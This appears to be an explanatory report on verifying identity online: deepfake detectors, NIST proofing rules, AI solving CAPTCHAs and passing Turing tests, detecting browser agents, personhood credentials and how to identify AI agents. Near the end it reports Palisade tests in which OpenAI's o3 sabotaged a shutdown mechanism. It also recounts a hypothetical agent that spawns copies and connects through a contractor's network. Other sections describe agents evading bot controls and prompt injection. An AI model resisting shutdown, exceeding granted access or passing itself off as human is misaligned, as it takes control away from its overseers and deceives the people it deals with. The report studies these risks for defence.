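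Researchers often score detectors by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, created more than 500,000 fake images with recent methods and ran existing detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst scored 50%. Ordinary image compression could reduce performance significantly. Sumsub, an identity verification company with a commercial interest in the problem, hosts the code and data, which anyone can download to repeat the test.

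Deepfake detectors also perform poorly on fakes already in circulation, according to several tests summarised in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, openly available detectors lost about half their AUC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. On a collection of images that deceive people, leading detectors did little better than chance. The paper also presents its own detector, so its summary may emphasise the weaknesses of others. Social media clips are also harder to judge than selfies, since an identity service can set the resolution and instructions and reject blurry images. Even so, a detector with an AUC near 50% is almost useless, and a service that relies on a vendor's score from familiar data won't know that its detector has stopped working.

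### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 applications, 0.5% of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of genuine applicants. It would flag 4,750 fakes and 19,900 genuine applicants, so about 81% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
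| Fake | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged application is fake is

$$\frac{4{,}750}{4{,}750 + 19{,}900} \approx 0.19$$

so about four alarms in five accuse an honest person. The detector is still useful. Before the check, 1 application in 200 was fake, compared with about 1 in 3,900 among those that pass. But if the service automatically rejects everyone it flags, it turns away 19,900 honest people to stop 4,750 fakes.

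There are 199 genuine applicants for every fake one, so if a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine applicants, only 19% of its alarms are correct. Raising the detection rate to 99% increases that share only to 20%. Keeping detection at 95% but cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.5% increases it to 49%, because most of the original alarms are genuine applicants flagged by mistake.

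NIST recommends manual review alongside automated decisions about forged media. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 24,650 flagged applications would take about 4,100 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Looking at the same pictures again would also achieve little, because people are bad at telling forged images from real ones. Reviewers need different evidence, such as a letter to an address already on record or an appointment at an office.

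The estimate of 250 missed fakes also depends on each fraudster trying only once. Someone who submits 20 applications, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. In practice, a fake that works once will often work again, which is worse for the service. NIST therefore requires defences against automated enrolment and recommends checking whether many applications come from one device or arrive unusually fast.

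### Making the evidence harder to fake

NIST's rules for remote proofing require the service to look for signs that video doesn't come from a genuine camera, such as software that emulates a camera or an entire phone. The service must also analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation and document how often its tools miss known fakes. Employees conducting video interviews have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between their face and the camera. These controls make attacks take more work, but most depend on finding flaws in the fake, and generators will probably produce fakes with fewer flaws each year.

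NIST recommends but doesn't require that services authenticate the camera or use *attestation*, which is signed evidence from the device about what hardware and software it is running. A secure chip in the phone could sign each image as the camera records it, and the server could refuse anything unsigned. A better video generator wouldn't help an attacker produce that signature. But the chip would also sign real images of a mask, so the service still needs a liveness check.

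Chips can do the same for documents. An electronic passport stores its holder's details and photograph together with a signature from the issuing state. A phone reads the chip by radio, and the server verifies the signature as it would verify a certificate. A forger can't produce that signature, even with a perfect copy of the printed page. NIST's limits on document errors apply only to inspecting images, so they don't cover this kind of check. The signature proves only that the state issued those details, so the service still has to match the photograph to the person holding the passport.

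Verifying identity in person removes the video link, so an attacker can't inject fake video into it. When an operator collects a biometric sample in person, NIST requires them to check the applicant's face or fingers for unnatural materials. Operators can also handle the document and inspect it under ultraviolet light. Because operators can be bribed, NIST requires controls against collusion by staff.

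An office visit can also help against fraud that involves no fake face or document. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of an attacker who poses as a potential employer and persuades a person to hand over their identity documents. In other versions, the victim completes the proofing process under false pretences. The face, passport and liveness are then all genuine, so even a perfect deepfake detector would miss the fraud. NIST's countermeasures include training staff to notice coercion and sending notice of the enrolment to an address the service has already confirmed.

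### Government and bank credentials

A service can also rely on an identity check that someone else has already done. A *mobile driver's licence* is a verifiable credential, stored on a phone, that a US state signs after checking the holder's identity. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2026), issued a statement explaining how banks may use such credentials when customers open accounts. It issued the statement jointly with staff of the Federal Reserve, the federal deposit insurer, the credit union regulator and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

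Under FinCEN's definition, the issuer of a verifiable digital credential signs its data, cryptography ties the credential to a device, and the user unlocks it with something like a PIN or a fingerprint. A photograph of a plastic licence has none of these properties, even if an app displays it. Mondaq's *Regulators Clear Path For Verifiable Digital Credentials In Customer Identification*, a legal commentary, describes this emphasis on authentication as more significant than the recognition of digital credentials itself.

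The statement permits banks to use government credentials but doesn't require it. An unexpired credential can count as government identification if it shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must still form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, and must consider any signs of fraud. If a private company issued the credential, the bank must ensure that the company authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. FinCEN states that its answers don't change existing legal requirements. Biometric Update's *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance* relays advice that banks should establish exactly what a successful technical check means, including whose keys they trust and whether they check that a credential is still valid.

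Signed credentials seem to be the best of these defences against AI-generated documents, because verifying a signature doesn't require anyone to judge a picture. But they concentrate risk in the issuer. If a licensing office issues a mobile licence to an impostor, every bank that accepts it will misidentify that person. Few people have signed credentials yet. Biometric Update's *US pushes digital identity as cornerstone of crypto ambitions* put the number issued at more than five million in 2025, roughly two for every hundred US adults.

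### Privacy and exclusion costs

Each method asks for personal data or equipment that some applicants will be unwilling or unable to provide.

| Method | Attack it makes harder | Attack that remains | Privacy cost | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness checks and media analysis | Photographs, masks, cruder deepfakes | Fakes unlike those used in testing | The service collects face images or video | Older people and people with darker skin, on some products |
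| Signed capture hardware | Injected video | A fake in front of a genuine camera | Device identifiers can link a person's applications | Owners of old or modified phones |
| Document with a chip | Forged or altered documents | A stolen document with a convincing face | The service may receive more details than it needs | People with no passport or no phone that can read one |
| In-person proofing | Injected video, most presentation attacks | Expert forgeries, bribed staff | Staff see, and may copy, identity documents | People who live far away or can't easily travel |
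| Government or bank credential | Forged document images | A credential issued to the wrong person | In some designs, the issuer can learn where people use it | People without a smartphone, a bank account or a participating issuer |

NIST's rules reduce some of the privacy risks by requiring services to get explicit consent before collecting biometric data, publish how long they keep it, and have a process for deleting it. These protections matter more for faces than for passwords because people can't replace their faces after a leak.

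NIST recommends *trusted referees* for applicants whom the usual process would exclude. These are trained staff who can weigh unusual evidence and decide whether to enrol someone. People who may need one include those with disabilities, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people who lost their documents in a natural disaster. A referee can admit an honest researcher whose face the software keeps rejecting, but an impostor can also claim to have lost everything in a flood. The referee faces much the same decision as a help desk employee whose caller reports a lost phone, and needs evidence besides the applicant's face, voice and story.

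## Telling a human from an AI, and one human from many accounts

Many services don't need to know a user's name. Suppose the AI developer gives every member of the public a free monthly allowance on one of its ordinary models. It doesn't care who they are, but it loses money if one of them collects a thousand allowances. Checking everyone's passport could cost more than the allowance is worth and would put off people who want privacy. The developer can ask for less, but it has to decide which of four facts it needs:

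- *identity*: the user is a particular person, such as the holder of a certain passport;
- *personhood*: the user is a person and not a program;
- *distinctness*: the user is a person with no other account at the service;
- *presence*: the person is there now, making this request.

Proving one of these things can leave others unproven. A bank that checked a customer's passport last year knows whose account it is, but not whether the customer or a program with the saved password is using it today. A liveness check shows that a living person is in front of the camera, but the same person could pass it forty times and open forty accounts. An electoral roll lists each voter once, so each entry is a different person, but a postal ballot doesn't show who filled it in.

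In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many people by holding many accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. Checking that each commenter was human wouldn't have been enough to protect the consultation, because one paid worker can submit hundreds of comments.

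### Puzzles and conversations

A *CAPTCHA* is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early ones, from the 2000s, showed distorted letters. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common kind today, has the user click on every bicycle or traffic light in a grid of photographs. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would be a weak barrier, because programs can forward it to human workers who solve it for a fraction of a cent.

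Machines can now solve CAPTCHA puzzles themselves. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program that passed every test, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. It needed an average of 2.7 image challenges per test, while a human needed 3.5 under the same conditions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and only one person was tested. The program's average fell from 8.4 challenges to 2.7 when it ran with a real user's cookies and browsing history. reCAPTCHA's decisions apparently depended on this data as well as the answers, and programs can use browsers that contain such data.

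Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, removed that advantage by starting every session in a fresh browser with no history. Their program still passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions, using free models on an ordinary laptop. It solved only 58% of one type of challenge and 43.5% of the other, but reCAPTCHA can show several challenges in a session, which probably explains the higher overall rate. With a 58% success rate, the chance of solving at least one of three independent challenges is $1 - 0.42^3$, or about 93%. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also report that someone with no programming skill can defeat reCAPTCHA by instructing an AI assistant in plain English.

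Adler and colleagues point out that many services use CAPTCHAs only to make abuse unprofitable. That defence has also weakened. An earlier AI solver cost 2.4 cents per challenge, more than a human worker, but running a free model on a laptop costs almost nothing.

Making the puzzles harder doesn't help for long, because nearly everyone has to be able to solve them. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues suggested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual logic puzzles, as a promising replacement. At the time, people solved 80% of its puzzles and the best programs 31%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version of the corpus by July 2026, so a puzzle that stops such a model would also stop many people.

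Conversation has also become a less reliable way to tell a human from an AI. In a *Turing test*, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and judges whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games in a public online test, while people passed in 66%. In a controlled experiment the next year, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and people in 67%.

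Interrogators in those games could call both people and machines human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a harder format. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then had to choose which was human. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

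A service that admitted whichever partner seemed more human would therefore have admitted GPT-4.5 nearly three times as often as the person. The interrogators had no special training, and the most accurate were those who said something bizarre or tried to override the AI's instructions. A specialist with an hour might do better, but few services can spend even five minutes of staff time on each new user. Developers have also released stronger models since.

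### Detecting agents by how they use a browser

A website can monitor how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse instead of setting a task. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browser agents with 56 university students. All of them booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the experiment. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved continuously across the screen. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only milliseconds between keys. People typed more slowly and with far less regular timing.

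Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish humans from AI agents and to name the agent. They scored it by *F1*, which combines how often its labels are right with the share of each group it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| What the classifier used | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details, such as screen size and fonts | 0.82 | Not tested |
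| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The right-hand column better reflects a real website, because its pages will differ from those in the experiment. Agents that the classifier has never seen will also visit the site.

These scores are averages over seven agents and one human group, so they don't directly give the rate at which the classifier mistakes people for agents. The test set had only about 109 human sessions. Even if those sessions were independent and the classifier made no mistakes on them, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than that because each student contributed several sessions and all were undergraduates. A person who dictates text or navigates by keyboard because of a disability may look more like an agent than any of these students did.

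Mouse movement may not remain a reliable signal, either. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded mouse movement from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, and describes another agent, Skyvern, as behaving like a human. Wang and colleagues saw no continuous mouse movement from any of the seven agents they tested, including Skyvern. The two studies may have tested different versions or measured movement differently, but a website can't rely on a signal that depends on such details. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents imitate people more closely.

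Detection in current use may be much weaker than in the experiment. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a large web security company, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The seventh, Manus, appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so it was probably caught because it identifies itself. Some agents do this with Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which an agent signs its requests. As Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains, the signature verifies the agent's provider but doesn't show whether the user authorised a particular action. Anyone who wants an agent to pass as a person can leave the signature out.

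### How a personhood credential works

Because a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is human, a service could ask people for a signature that programs can't get on their own. Adler and colleagues call this a *personhood credential*. It relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace where the holder uses it.

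In one design that they sketch, the credential works as follows:

1. The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a real person who hasn't enrolled before, such as a passport. The issuer records that this passport has been used, but not which credential it led to.
2. The applicant's phone generates a private key $sk$ and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, and the private key stays on the phone.
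3. When the applicant opens an account somewhere, the phone proves to the service that it holds the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also computes a number for that service alone, a *nullifier*, which the service stores with the account.
5. The credential expires after a set period, and the holder has to renew it.

Step 3 uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The colour-blind verifier in Carlson's example becomes convinced that the two wallets differ without learning which one is red. Likewise, the service learns that the phone's key is on the list but not whose key it is.

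In simplified form, the nullifier in step 4 is

$$n = H(sk \,\|\, v)$$

where $v$ is the name of the service and $H$ is a hash function. The phone proves that it used the same $sk$ here as in step 3, so the user can't make up a new number. If someone tries to open a second account with the AI developer, the same $sk$ and $v$ give the same $n$, and the developer refuses. It can also keep out a user it has banned. A dating site has a different $v$ and gets an unrelated number, so the two companies can't match their users even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

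Websites can still track people by other means, including the browser details that help detect agents. The proof also shows only that someone enrolled at some point and that a device now has the key. Of the four facts, the credential establishes personhood and distinctness at enrolment but not presence, and it withholds identity by design.

### Government records, iris scans and social vouching

The cryptography is the same whoever issues the credential, so distinctness depends on how well the issuer spots people who enrol twice.

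| Basis | How the issuer finds duplicates | Main weakness | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | Checks whether someone has already used the same document or tax number | Some people hold several documents, and states can create false ones | People without official documents |
| Iris scans | Compares each new scan with all earlier ones | Everyone has to trust the scanner and the handling of body data | People who can't reach a scanner, or refuse to use one |
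| Social vouching | Looks at who vouches for whom | One person can enrol through separate social circles | People with few connections among members |

Government records are the easiest starting point because the state has already done most of the identity checking. A private issuer can use those checks by verifying the digital signature in an electronic passport.

Iris scans don't depend on papers, but looking for duplicates is far more demanding than confirming one person's identity. NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 may be adequate for comparing a selfie with one passport, but a registry has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With 6 million members, a system with that error rate would wrongly match each newcomer to about

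$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 600$$

strangers. To wrongly reject only 1% of newcomers, the registry would need a false match rate of about 1 in 600 million.

Worldcoin, the largest iris registry, announced six million sign-ups in July 2024. It scans irises with a purpose-built device, the Orb. The Orb's makers have published its design, but Adler and colleagues note that this doesn't fully settle whether a given device has hidden functions. Several governments have investigated Worldcoin or restricted its data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. Two of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that first developed Worldcoin. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and say that their paper endorses no particular system.

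Social vouching admits an applicant when enough existing members confirm that they know them, without requiring a document or body scan. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but colleagues in one city and relatives in another may unknowingly vouch for separate accounts held by the same person. Vouching systems have also been much smaller than those that use documents or body scans. Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

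### Lending, power and exclusion

The most damaging objection is that people can lend, sell, or be forced to hand over their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then turn their accounts over to AI. Their main replies are expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder still has the credential. Both make a sold credential less valuable, but repeated checks are hard to do without collecting the personal data the scheme is meant to avoid. Letting people cancel and replace credentials would help victims of theft or coercion, and buyers would pay less for a credential the seller could cancel. If replacement is too easy, though, one person can end up with several working credentials.

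Issuers would also gain power. The cryptography stops an issuer from tracking people online, but doesn't stop it from refusing credentials to dissidents or creating them for people who don't exist. Because the credentials are anonymous, a service couldn't tell the invented people from real ones. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits and a choice of several issuers. A choice of issuers protects against refusal but weakens distinctness, because one person can collect five allowances if the AI developer accepts credentials from five issuers.

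People without documents may be shut out. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They reply that issuers can use other kinds of evidence and that services can make the credential optional. The second reply seems weaker because, if most users have a credential, others may treat anyone without one as a probable bot. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people could discount what unverified users say.

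### The price of a false crowd

Suppose lending can't be stopped. If a service allows $m$ accounts per credential and an attacker can rent a credential for a price $r$, then $A$ accounts cost

$$C = \frac{A}{m} \, r$$

If a service allows one account per credential and renting a credential costs $5 (an invented price), ten thousand accounts cost an attacker $50,000, compared with $240 for solving ten thousand CAPTCHAs at 2.4 cents each. To replace a banned account, the attacker has to pay for another credential, because the nullifier blocks the old one from opening a new account.

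Whether a cost of $5 per account stops an attack depends on what each account earns before it is banned. If the free allowance is worth $3, the attacker loses $2 per account and has no financial reason to continue. If each account brings in $20 from a romance scam, ten thousand accounts make a profit of $150,000. The cost is also unlikely to deter someone who needs only one convincing false identity, since they pay $5 in total.

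The effect is largest on the biggest attacks. At $5 each, 18 million comments from separate identities would have cost $90 million, and the organisers would have needed 18 million people willing to lend their credentials. But rent could fall well below $5 in places where that is a day's income, and a gang that seizes people's phones pays no rent. Lenders can also rent out an account at each of many services, and since nobody can link those accounts, a ban at one service has no effect at the others. Personhood credentials therefore make mass impersonation more expensive but don't prevent it, and the added expense depends mostly on how poor the lenders are or how easily they can be intimidated.

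### A real person who hands over the session

Suppose nobody rents or steals anything. A man joins a dating site that requires a personhood credential. He enrolled honestly, has no other account there, and unlocks the phone himself. Then he gives the open session to an AI agent and tells it to talk to his matches. Each check produced a correct result, but his matches are talking to a program.

Carlson's fourth premise is that whoever passes the check is the one who acts. That premise fails here, and stronger cryptography would not help, because the person using the key is entitled to use it.

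The site could ask for a fresh fingerprint every hour. That would make renting an account more expensive, since the lender would have to stay available all day. But a man who let an agent use his own account would spend only perhaps ten seconds an hour on the checks, and the agent could write all the messages in between. The site could also look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours, as Adler and colleagues suggest. That would again rely on behavioural detection, which could wrongly accuse someone who sleeps badly.

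The credential limits the man to one such account instead of a thousand, and it lets the site keep him from coming back if it catches him. That is enough for the AI developer's free allowance, because it doesn't matter who types the prompts as long as each person gets one share. But the dating site has promised its members that they are talking to a person, and the credential can't show whether a person is still using the account after login.

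## What counts as the same AI agent

The dating site can ban the man who handed over his account, because his credential will give the same number if he comes back. Banning the agent would be harder. The man may have used a model that millions of other people use, instructions he wrote in a minute, and a rented computer that has since deleted the running program. Banning the model would shut out everyone else who uses it, and banning the deleted program would achieve nothing.

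*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, says it is hard to decide what counts as the same AI agent because agents have nothing like a body. A person stays recognisable through sleep and a change of job, while an operator can copy or replace every part of an agent. The survey separates four levels of AI identity because a method that suits one level often fails at another.

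### Four levels of identity

At the *model* level, two AIs are the same if they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same architecture, the structure that uses those numbers. A hash of the weights can record this. Developers also publish *model cards*, which describe training data, intended uses and test results, but a card doesn't prove that a company is running the model described. Matching weights don't show what an AI is doing or for whom, since a bank's assistant and a scammer's may use the same model. A hash also can't measure how similar two models are, so a little extra training makes a new model by this criterion even if its behaviour hardly changes.

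At the *agent* level, sameness depends on configuration, which consists of the tools an agent may use, its persona and its *system prompt* (the standing instructions that the model reads before any request). A hash of the prompt can record part of this, as can an *agent card*, a file in which the operator lists the agent's name and skills. No third party has to confirm the card. An agent's behaviour can also change while its stored configuration stays the same. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker places instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Otsuka and colleagues think most identity-related weaknesses arise at this level.

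A *workload* is one running instance of a program. Two requests come from the same workload if the same process sent them, and a short-lived certificate can record which process that was. This identity distinguishes copies that run at the same time, but it ends when the process does and doesn't show which instructions the process is following.

At the fourth level, *delegated authority*, two agents are the same if they act for the same principal under the same grant of permission, which a signed token can record. Otsuka and colleagues treat this level as slightly different from the others, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a grant. If an engineer gives one grant to two agents and one of them deletes a database, the grant can be traced to the engineer but doesn't show which agent deleted it.

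None of these records covers an agent's past interactions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses another unit, the *instance*, which is a user together with a history of interaction. An instance usually corresponds to one chat session. Two sessions that start with the same model and prompt can later behave differently because of what people have typed into them.

Many organisations don't identify their agents at any of these levels. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate parties with their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

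### Five hard cases

The table applies each criterion to five cases. "Same" means that the copies, or the agent before and after the change, count as one agent under that criterion. The last row gives the purpose each criterion suits best.

| Case | Model | Configuration | Workload | History | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner runs a thousand copies | Same | Same | Different | Different once they start work | Same |
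| The model is new, the rest is unchanged | Different | Same | Different after a restart | Same, if memory carries over | Same |
| The system prompt is new | Same | Different | Different after a restart | Same, if memory carries over | Same |
| The operator restores a backup | Same | Same | Different | Same up to the backup | Same, unless the grant has expired |
| The agent starts sub-agents | Often different | Different | Different | Different | Same principal, ideally a narrower grant |
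| Best suited to | Recalling a flawed model | Blaming faulty instructions | Stopping one copy | Reconstructing an incident | Blaming a principal, revoking permission, counting votes |

Suppose a marketplace lets buyers' agents rate suppliers. If it counts workloads, an owner who starts a thousand copies of an agent gets a thousand votes. Otsuka and colleagues warn of this Sybil attack, which requires only computing power. If the marketplace counts models instead, a thousand customers who use the same model have to share one vote. Counting principals avoids both errors, and personhood credentials would let the marketplace do it without learning anyone's name. But if a malicious web page hijacks one copy, the owner needs workload identity to stop that copy without stopping the others.

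**A replaced model.** Suppose the supplier of the engineer's overnight agent replaces its model at midnight. In the morning the agent has the same name, prompt and permissions, but the developer granted those permissions after testing the old model. Chan and colleagues recommend changing the system's identifier whenever the model changes. As an example of outdated records, they note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its capabilities and risks. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the original wood remains. No rule says how much change makes a new agent. This matters less for blame, because the engineer is still the principal and a new model doesn't cancel responsibility for what the old one did.

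Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one with a system prompt to book a flight to Istanbul and the other with a prompt to book one to Copenhagen. The copies have identical weights but may compete for the same money. If a developer approves an agent based only on its model, someone can change the agent's prompt from "run the test suite" to "send the results to this address" and the agent will stay approved.

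Suppose an agent sends a wrong payment at noon and its operator restores a backup from nine that morning. The restored agent has no memory of the payment. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should keep its identifier so that its record of incidents stays attached. This seems right, since an operator could otherwise clear a bad record by restoring a backup.

It gets harder if the original agent is still running. Call the nine o'clock agent $A$, the original at noon $B$ and the restored copy $C$. Each of the later two has a good claim to be $A$, but identity would then require

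$$B = A \;\text{ and }\; C = A \;\Rightarrow\; B = C$$

and $B$ and $C$ are plainly different, because only one of them sent the payment. Chan and colleagues' solution for such branches is to give each a new identifier with a link to its ancestor's. Two agents can descend from the same one without contradiction, so descent is a better thing to record here than sameness.

**Sub-agents.** In a story by Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a user lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. A complete chain of grants would lead investigators to the user, but they would also need links between parent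 agents and sub-agents to identify which program made the mistake.

### An identifier for each instance

Chan and colleagues propose an ID with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The ID would come with the system's documentation, a record of its incidents, and links to ancestors and descendants. If an agent starts flooding several websites with malformed requests, each site could report the same ID to the *deployer*, the company that runs the agent for its user, and the deployer could shut the agent down. Blocking the agent's API key at one site would protect only that site.

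A recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, the claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures address the first two conditions. The third is harder because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The recipient also has to trust that the author got the facts right.

The main objection is that the scheme depends on deployers, and people who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. Even users who have a deployer can paste an old conversation into a new session, which breaks the new session's link to the old one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that services could require IDs for risky actions, such as large payments, and limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests. That would deter casual abuse, but honest people who run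 their own models would need an easy way to get an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that extending IDs to all software may be infeasible, in which case a dishonest agent could avoid the requirement by posing as an ordinary program. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

### A hash of the model and its settings

An identifier can also come from the agent's own contents. Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that hashes a model's parameters and software version into its identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. A broader version could include the configuration:

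$$h = H(w \,\|\, v \,\|\, p \,\|\, u)$$

where $w$ is the weights, $v$ the software version, $p$ the system prompt and $u$ the list of tools. Had the engineer's agent used such an identifier, its old credential would have stopped working at midnight.

This hash is both too strict and too loose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt creates a new agent with no history, so an agent updated weekly would go through 52 identities a year, and an operator could escape a bad record by moving a comma. The hash is too loose because a thousand copies of an agent have the same $h$, so nobody can use it to stop just one of them, and because $h$ doesn't change when an attacker hijacks an agent through something it reads. A permanent name with a signed, dated list of hashes would fix the first problem, since the name would identify the agent and the hashes would show which version was running when.

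### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues, writing as lawyers and philosophers, distinguish *thin* identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which groups AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because an owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. Similarly, if a shop assistant commits murder, the law punishes the assistant rather than only holding the shop liable. But a penalty works only if it falls on whatever is pursuing the goal. If Anna always gets the blame for her twin Betty's misbehavior, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

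It isn't clear where the boundary of a single AI agent lies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt warned that no other copy would ever run. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat the survival of copies as relevant to their own survival. This is fairly weak evidence, since small changes of wording affect models for many reasons, and the effect of saying "the machine" appeared only in o3.

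Their proposal is meant to work without an answer. An *A-corp* ("algorithmic corporation") is a legal entity that named people own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. A public registry records the A-corp's owners and its public key.
2. An AI manager receives the private key and can issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to make purchases up to $100.
3. Anything an AI does with those permissions counts in law as the A-corp's act.
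4. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and be sued, so victims can claim compensation from its assets and, in some cases, from its owners.

The AIs inside an A-corp can copy themselves, merge or disappear while the A-corp remains the same legal entity. Carlson wanted a distributed ledger to replace the certificate issuer, but Arbel and colleagues prefer an ordinary registry with the state as the root of trust. They consider blockchain's distinctive features a drawback because the registry is meant to let the state govern AIs through known owners.

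Step 3 makes Carlson's fourth premise, that whoever passes the check is the one who acts, true by legal rule, so a victim doesn't have to find out which AI used the key. But an A-corp pays for what an attacker does after hijacking one of its agents, and the rule doesn't help anyone identify the attacker.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. It holds that every AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so an AI manager should share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their assets and disappear, and the survivors should act like coherent agents that respond to fines. However, the assets belong to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner has little reason to let an AI spend them on its private goals and might take everything out as dividends. A fine would then hurt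 the owner and barely change the AI's incentives. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners of successful A-corps may choose to give AIs a kind of salary in the form of permission to spend. That could happen, but it is an uncertain basis for a legal system, and badly run A-corps would disappear only after they had done damage. The case for thin identity is much stronger, because a registry that links keys to named owners would be useful even if no AI ever responded to a fine.

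### Official records

Some government records could already identify an AI or its principal. China requires providers to file public-facing generative AI services with its internet regulator, and Otsuka and colleagues describe each filing as an official identity record. Since September 2025, China has also required machine-readable labels that attribute AI-generated content to the system that produced it. But each filing covers a whole service, so a thousand agents running on one service share an entry.

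The European Union's eIDAS 2.0 regulation mandates digital identity wallets for citizens, and Otsuka and colleagues think the same cryptography could extend to authorising agents. This would identify an agent's principal, but not which agent acted. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency addresses agents more directly in its October 2025 guidance, which calls on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. Neither measure settles who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions, and Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026.

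### Whether one identifier is enough

A record with several linked identifiers can serve purposes that a single identifier can't. An operator needs each copy of an agent to have its own identifier in order to stop one hijacked copy out of a thousand, while the marketplace needs all the copies to share one so that their owner gets only one vote. For the engineer's agent, the record could name the engineer as principal and give the model version, a hash of the configuration, the running instance and any parent agent. Each service should get only the part it needs, because anyone who saw the whole record could also follow the engineer from service to service.

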